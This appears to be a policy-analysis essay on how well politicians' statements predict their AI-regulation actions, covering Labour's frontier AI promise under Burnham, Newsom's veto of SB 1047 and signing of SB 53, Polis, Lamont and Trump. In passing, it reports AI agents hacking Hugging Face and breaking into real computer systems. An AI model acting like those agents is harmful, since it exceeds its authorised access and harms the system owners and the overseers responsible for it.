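Later that month, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to ask Burnham to support a bill by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, to ban superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The letter committed its signatories to slightly more than ControlAI's statement did, because it named a bill. But Sobel's is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law without government support.

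Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a fuller explanation at Labour's autumn conference. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he claimed Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

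Lawyers disagreed with Narayan about copyright. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said he was overstating the law. Training a model on unlicensed material can infringe copyright but is unlikely to be a crime, and the owners usually have to sue. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, another law firm, pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI as the closest the British courts had come to testing the question. Getty dropped its complaint about training because it accepted there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK. A company that trains its models abroad can therefore avoid the supposed ban and still sell to British customers.

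Even if Narayan had been right about the law, his argument wouldn't explain why the government changed its mind. Copyright law and the shortage of data centres were much the same when Labour wrote its manifesto. The companies that Labour promised to regulate were mostly training their models abroad then, too.

Britain's dependence on foreign models is a better reason for caution. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that British companies need quick access to the best American models, partly to find security flaws before attackers do. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. A strict British law might push the UK figure up towards the EU's. But Britain had no frontier AI law at the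 time, so keeping the promise can't have caused the 7 percent.

Parliament's committees were unpersuaded. In a letter published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Sobel chairs the committee, so its report was not wholly independent of his campaign, though its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress rather than superintelligence.

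The most direct response to the government came in November from a committee on which Labour MPs hold seven of the 11 seats. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, will get access to new models before release, or that any action will follow when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants a bill in the next session and a separate regulator with powers to pause risky training and prohibit deployment.

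### A clause in another bill

In October 2026 the government moved towards binding powers through its existing Cyber Security and Resilience Bill rather than a bill on AI. The bill tightens security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. On 12 October the government said it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment.

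Commentators disagreed about how much the amendment would do. Smith wrote that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. The developer of a model used by an energy company could fall within the bill as a critical supplier. The security entrepreneur Miller, in *Cyber security*, wrote that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Reporting of near misses would remain voluntary. Smith was writing against the clause and Miller sells products for monitoring AI agents, so each had some reason to read it as they did.

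Much depends on the detailed rules that ministers write later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. According to Miller, when Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her, which suggests the government had no example ready.

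Whether the clause keeps Labour's promise depends on how strictly one reads the promise. The clause would be binding and might apply to the right companies, so a lenient coder could mark the promise as partly fulfilled and so count it among the 86 percent. A stricter coder would ask whether the law's main duties fall on developers of the most powerful models and apply before something goes wrong. The clause fails that test on Miller's reading, but it might pass on Smith's if ministers used their discretion fully.

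### Burnham's four principles

Burnham did not write the 2024 manifesto, and AI was not among his priorities when he took office. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, said AI had seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him. His statements became much stronger on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees.

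Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that "humans have to remain in control of this technology", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He read from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute. The institute believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham then set out four principles. Byrne, who chairs the committee that had called for an AI bill, told him that they echoed the committee's report. The table compares the principles with the laws that could put them into effect in Britain.

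| Burnham's principle | What a law could require | What the government had done by 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | A regulator with power to pause training or stop a release | Proposed an international agreement |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Compulsory reporting by AI developers | Asked companies to be transparent and proposed the cyber clause |
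| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | A legal right of access to models | Offered the AI Security Institute's help with evaluation |
| AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Controls on releasing dangerous models | Paid for cyber defences and planned a biosecurity laboratory |

The third column comes mostly from the government's account, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It names only one bill that the government will pass, the cyber security bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That duty falls mainly on the organisations attacked, not on the companies whose models make the attacks possible.

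Some of Burnham's actions suggest that he took AI risk seriously, because they required him to give something up. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he told MPs he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, and prime ministers rarely admit they were wrong a few months earlier. The October Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts the extra money for the AI Security Institute at £120 million. A government that didn't take the danger seriously would have preferred to spend that money elsewhere. But the spending only shows that the government is willing to study AI and defend against it, not that it is willing to restrict the companies that build it.

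Burnham also moved the promise to the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, where he has less power than in Parliament. He leads a large majority in Parliament, but in the G20 he needs the agreement of other governments, including President Trump's. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, the year Britain chairs the group. Seeking an international agreement is sensible, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. It is also a promise he can hardly break, because he can blame the other countries if the talks fail. Britain could pass a bill on incident reporting without waiting for them, and the government's own cyber clause suggests that it thinks British law can reach foreign developers.

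Labour had not kept its promise by early December 2026, 29 months after the election. It still had time, since the next general election need not take place until August 2029. A forecaster can adjust the 86 percent baseline for the delay. Suppose that 70 percent of the promises British governments eventually keep have produced at least a bill by this stage, and that broken promises never produce one. The chance that Labour will still keep this promise is then

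0.86 × 0.30 ÷ (0.86 × 0.30 + 0.14) ≈ 65%

If 90 percent of kept promises have produced a bill by this stage, the chance that this one will be kept falls to 38 percent. Nobody seems to have measured that share. The lower figure seems more reasonable to me, because this promise is harder to keep than most and ministers spent October explaining why no bill was needed. Burnham's speech raises the chance a little. The cyber clause does much more to raise the chance that a lenient coder will eventually rate the promise "partly fulfilled". The next King's Speech will be a good test, because the committee has asked for a bill in that session and Burnham can no longer say that he doesn't understand the danger.

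### Newsom's veto message

On 29 September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on frontier AI. It would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The state Assembly had passed the bill by 41 votes to 9, Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports, but business groups had urged Newsom to block it.

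A veto message is an unusually good record of a politician's position because the governor has to explain in writing a decision he has just made. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether anyone was using a system in high-risk settings. He committed to working with legislators and experts on a way forward, "including legislation and regulation".

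That commitment was easy to make because it had no date and described no bill. A governor who never meant to sign anything on frontier AI could have written the same sentence. The commitment didn't worry the opponents of SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for the veto and said in the same statement that it expected more work on AI standards the following year. Newsom strengthened the promise slightly by asking a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, to analyse the risks. Their findings would be public, so ignoring them would be a little embarrassing for him.

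Exactly one year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Doug Fiefia's Utah bill later used the same 15-day deadline and revenue threshold of $500 million a year. The table compares Newsom's message with the law.

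| What the veto message asked for | What SB 53 does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Became law a year later | Yes |
| "Safety protocols must be adopted" | Large developers must publish and follow their own | Partly, because each company writes its own plan |
| "Severe consequences" that are clear and enforceable | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Weakly |
| Rules informed by evidence | Followed the experts' report of June 2025 | Yes |
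| Rules that don't depend on a model's size or cost | Covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | No |
| Attention to whether a system is in high-risk use | Applies wherever companies use the model | No |

The fine is small compared with the companies' revenue. For a developer that only just passes the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's sales, and the leading developers earn many times the threshold. The law also doesn't require companies to be able to switch their models off, as SB 1047 would have.

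Newsom followed through on only the vague part of his veto message. Anyone who took his main objection at face value would have expected a law covering small and specialised models according to how people use them. SB 53 instead kept the computing threshold he had criticised and placed its heaviest duties on the richest companies, so it arguably covers fewer developers than the bill he vetoed.

Newsom may have changed his mind after reading the experts' report, which recommended greater openness by developers and incident reporting. But the simpler explanation is that he most disliked SB 1047's liability and its burden on California's AI industry, and emphasised the threshold because it sounded better. In his veto message, he warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that drives progress and noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. SB 53 left out most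 of what those companies had fought, and Anthropic endorsed it before he signed it.

When a leader rejects a bill, the interests that wanted it rejected may therefore be a better guide to the next version than the reasons he gives. In this case, those interests would have pointed to a disclosure law. They would not have shown whether he would sign any law, and on that question his message was right. But the message improved the forecast less than it seems, because by his own count he had signed over a dozen AI bills in the 30 days before the veto. An observer who never read the message could have expected him to sign a milder bill on frontier AI if the legislature sent him one.

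Newsom signed two more AI bills in September 2026, a few months before the end of his final term. They should count towards his 2024 promise only if they deal with catastrophic harm, since he had not treated the dozen bills on narrower risks as a substitute for one on frontier AI.

### Polis and Lamont

In Colorado, the governor's stated reservations about an AI law predicted his later actions better than his signature did. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed a law that required developers and users of high-risk AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take care to prevent discrimination. On the same day he wrote to legislators to express his reservations and urge them to revise the law before it took effect. The legislature first delayed the law's start from February to June 2026, and Polis then replaced it with a weaker law.

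Polis's letter was better evidence of what he would do than his signature was. A database that recorded only the signature would have listed him as a supporter of AI regulation, which would have made his actions in 2026 look surprising. Writing the letter was much easier than vetoing the bill, but because it went against his decision to sign, it was more revealing than the praise almost any governor gives a bill when signing it. He also said in advance what he wanted to change, so nobody can fairly accuse him of breaking a commitment when he changed it. The law concerned discrimination, so his record on it is little guide to how he would have treated a bill on catastrophic risk.

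In 2024, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, threatened to veto a broad AI bill that the state Senate had passed, and the House never voted on it. He resisted another version in 2025, but reportedly signed a broad AI law in 2026. If so, observers would have been wrong to treat his opposition to the two earlier bills as opposition to AI regulation in general.

Lamont's main worry was that Connecticut would get ahead of other states. That concern had lost much of its force by 2026, because California and New York had passed frontier AI laws, so events outside Connecticut may explain the change better than any new belief about AI. A veto threat is also hard to test, because it often keeps the bill from reaching the governor. The Connecticut House took Lamont at his word in 2024, so nobody found out whether he would have carried out the threat.

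### Trump and guardrails

President Trump is the clearest case of a leader who did more than his words suggested. In September 2026, as AI executives were calling for rules, he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Associated Press interpreted the post as dismissing international guardrails. The same week, he suggested he would not sign new rules.

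Two weeks later, on 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord in which the companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. In early October he chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new federal effort on "super intelligence". A prediction from his posts that he would do nothing would have been wrong.

Trump had signed an order in June that added some federal oversight of AI, and that order was a better clue. The posts can't have predicted it because it came first, and it doesn't show that he went back on them, so it belongs in the baseline. An observer who knew about the order had reason to discount what Trump said in September, much as one who had seen Polis's letter had reason to discount Polis's signature.

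The posts didn't commit Trump to anything, and they were aimed at an audience that likes strength and dislikes regulation. A president who intended to negotiate with the companies therefore had as much reason to write them as one who didn't. Read literally, the posts also fit quite well with what he did next. Trump said that the president should control AI, and the accord rests on his personal relations with six executives. A coder could accurately have recorded the posts as "opposes limits set by law", but not as "opposes any limits on AI".

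None of Trump's actions set binding limits. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The government's testing centre receives about $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. When Trump has used legal power on AI rules, he has often used it to oppose them, as with his December 2025 order against state AI laws. His actions went further than his statements, but only on oversight that companies can leave when they like.

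By December 2026 the British government, which had promised binding rules, and the American president, who had mocked the idea of guardrails, were both relying mainly on AI companies' cooperation. Their earlier statements would have predicted a much larger difference in policy. They faced similar pressures because both wanted AI investment, did not want to lose ground to other countries, and had just seen AI agents break into real computer systems.

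The next test for Trump may come in 2027, if the Democratic Congress sends him a bill that turns the accord into law. If he wants the companies to submit to outside audits, he would lose little by signing it. If he valued the accord mainly as a way to keep Congress from legislating, he would probably veto the bill, and he could cite his September post as the reason.
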